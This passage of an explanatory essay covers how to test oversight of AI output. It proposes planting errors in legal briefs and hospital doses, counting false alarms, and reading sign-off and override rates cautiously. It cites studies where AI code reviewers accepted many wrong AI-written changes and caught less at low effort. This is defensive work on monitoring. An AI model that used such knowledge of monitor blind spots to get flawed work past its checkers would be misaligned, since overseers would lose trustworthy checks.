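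When the researchers invented a case or swapped its name, they changed every mention of it in the brief so that nobody could find the error by comparing pages. They put errors into half the passages, which is sensible for testing software. But a person who finds something wrong in every second passage will start looking much harder than usual, so a firm that wants to measure everyday attention should plant only a few errors.

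The test also has to count false alarms, because a doctor who rejects every dose would catch all 50 planted errors. A doctor who changes 5% of the correct doses makes about 50 unnecessary changes a week, some of which could do harm.

A wrong dose planted as a test must never reach a patient, so the pharmacy needs software that blocks every dose on a list of planted ones. If it can't guarantee that, it should replay old cases on a training screen, although people pay more attention when they know they are being watched. Running both tests can show why doctors miss errors. If they catch 45 of 50 errors on the training screen in a quiet room but only 20 of 50 on the ward, they need more time or fewer interruptions. If they catch 20 in both places, they lack the knowledge or information to do better.

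No developer could ethically run such a test on the woman who asks a chatbot about lithium and ibuprofen, because nobody would be there to catch a planted error before she takes the tablets. Researchers can still run the test with volunteers who won't act on what they read.

### Following an error to the patient

The pharmacy should also record what happens after a doctor notices a planted error. Suppose the doctors notice 20 of the 50 errors but correct only 16 in time, because in the other four cases they decide to ask a senior colleague and the evening dose falls due first. The check then stops only 32% of the errors, although the doctors noticed 40%.

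The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a doctor can accept an AI's suggested dose with one click but needs six to change it, the hospital has made it easier to accept a wrong dose than to correct it.

### Sign-offs, overrides and certificates

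Hospitals and law firms usually have figures to show a regulator, such as sign-off rates, that are much easier to collect than evidence that the assigned person really checks. A 100% sign-off rate on 1,000 outputs shows that somebody approved them all, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked them.

Override rates depend on the tool as much as on the doctor, so they are less informative than they seem. Suppose that on each of two wards the tool recommends 1,000 doses and the doctors override 20. On the first ward, the tool made 20 errors and the doctors caught them all. On the second, it made 100 and they caught 20. Both wards have an override rate of 2%, but 80 wrong doses reached patients on the second ward and none on the first. The high override rates for drug alerts were hard to interpret for the same reason.

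Every doctor in the Pakistani trial could have shown a record of 20 hours of AI training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may well have helped. But the doctors were still prone to errors that the EU AI Act hopes to prevent by making overseers aware of automation bias.

A short oral examination would be better evidence than a certificate. Bodkin and colleagues propose one for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The proposal is for projects too large for anyone to plant errors in, but a law firm could adapt it by asking a lawyer about to sign a brief to explain why five of its thirty cases support her argument. That would quickly expose a lawyer who had read nothing, but it would be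 less likely to catch one who had read everything and missed a changed quotation.

### When a second AI system counts as a check

Since people have so little time, many firms now have another AI system do the checking. This can work well. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI code reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before a change was accepted. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people discovered only afterwards, which had got past whatever review the change received.

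Other results are less encouraging. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to a widely used program. They counted 55 as wrong under a stricter test, although all had passed the program's usual tests. At every setting, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. The true rate may be lower, since for 32 of the 55 it is debatable whether the task required what the stricter test checked. The errors were also unusually hard to catch, because easier ones would have failed the usual tests.

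A second system's value as a check depends mostly on whether it has information that the first one lacked. In the small experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs. The result depended on the model family and on whether the bug was visible in the code itself or could be found only with knowledge of an industry convention, such as how insurers divide up a premium. A second model that reads the same patient record as the insulin tool won't detect that the patient has stopped eating, whichever company built it. A citation checker connected to a legal database does have new information. Liu and colleagues found that even their best system was limited by the court records it couldn't open.

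The hospital can measure how independent its two checkers are by giving both the same planted errors. Suppose the AI checker catches 80 of 100 and the doctors catch 40. If their misses are unrelated, only 12 errors get past both (60% of the 20 that the AI checker misses). If the doctors catch only errors that the AI checker also catches, 20 get past, and the doctors add nothing. The hospital should run this test with the AI checker switched on, because doctors who know that software has already checked the work may check it less carefully.

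Somebody also has to deal with the false alarms. The best system Liu and colleagues tested, built on the older model GPT-5, caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but its overall score implies that about three in five of its warnings were false. That proportion would be higher in a careful firm's briefs, where real errors are rarer. A lawyer who finds that most warnings are false will soon start dismissing them, as doctors do with drug alerts.

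An AI checker's detection rate can also change without anyone on the ward noticing. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. If a hospital's software department switched to low effort to save money, the doctors' screens would look the same, so the pharmacy would have to plant its errors again after every such change.
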